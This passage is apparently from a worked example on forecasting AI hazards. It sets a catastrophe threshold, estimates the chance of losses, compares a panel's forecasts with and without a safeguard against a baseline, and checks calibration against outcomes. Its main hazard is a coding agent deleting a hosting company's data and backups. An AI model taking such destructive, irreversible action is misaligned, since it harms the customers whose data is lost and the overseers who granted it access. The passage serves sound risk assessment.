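Its catastrophe rule is the veto from the section on weighting, with the same 0.01% yearly threshold, extended to cover losses of $10 billion. Any hazard that crosses the threshold also needs a safety case reviewed by outsiders. The worst case the panel can describe for the coding agent is the deletion of a large hosting company's data and backups. The panel puts the chance of a $10 billion loss from this at 0.002%, which is below the threshold, but the company will check again before giving the agent access to any hosting company's backups. The biological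 weapon, with a 0.05% chance of 100,000 deaths, is well above the threshold.

The company then logs two forecasts, because its own safeguard will change the outcome. Without the safeguard, the median is still 600 cases. With it, the median is 120 and the 80% range is 48 to 300. A simple baseline, which multiplies last year's rate by this year's expected use and reduces the result by 80%, gives 160.

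At the end of the year, the log search finds about 150 cases, which is within the panel's range, but one hazard is a weak test. If the outcomes of all 12 hazards can be counted, about ten should fall within their 80% ranges. If fewer than six do, the company should widen its ranges, because that result would be very unlikely if the panel were well calibrated and the outcomes were independent.

The baseline was more accurate than the panel's median. If that happens again next year, the company could use the baseline for destroyed data and give the panel more time for hazards that have no such record.
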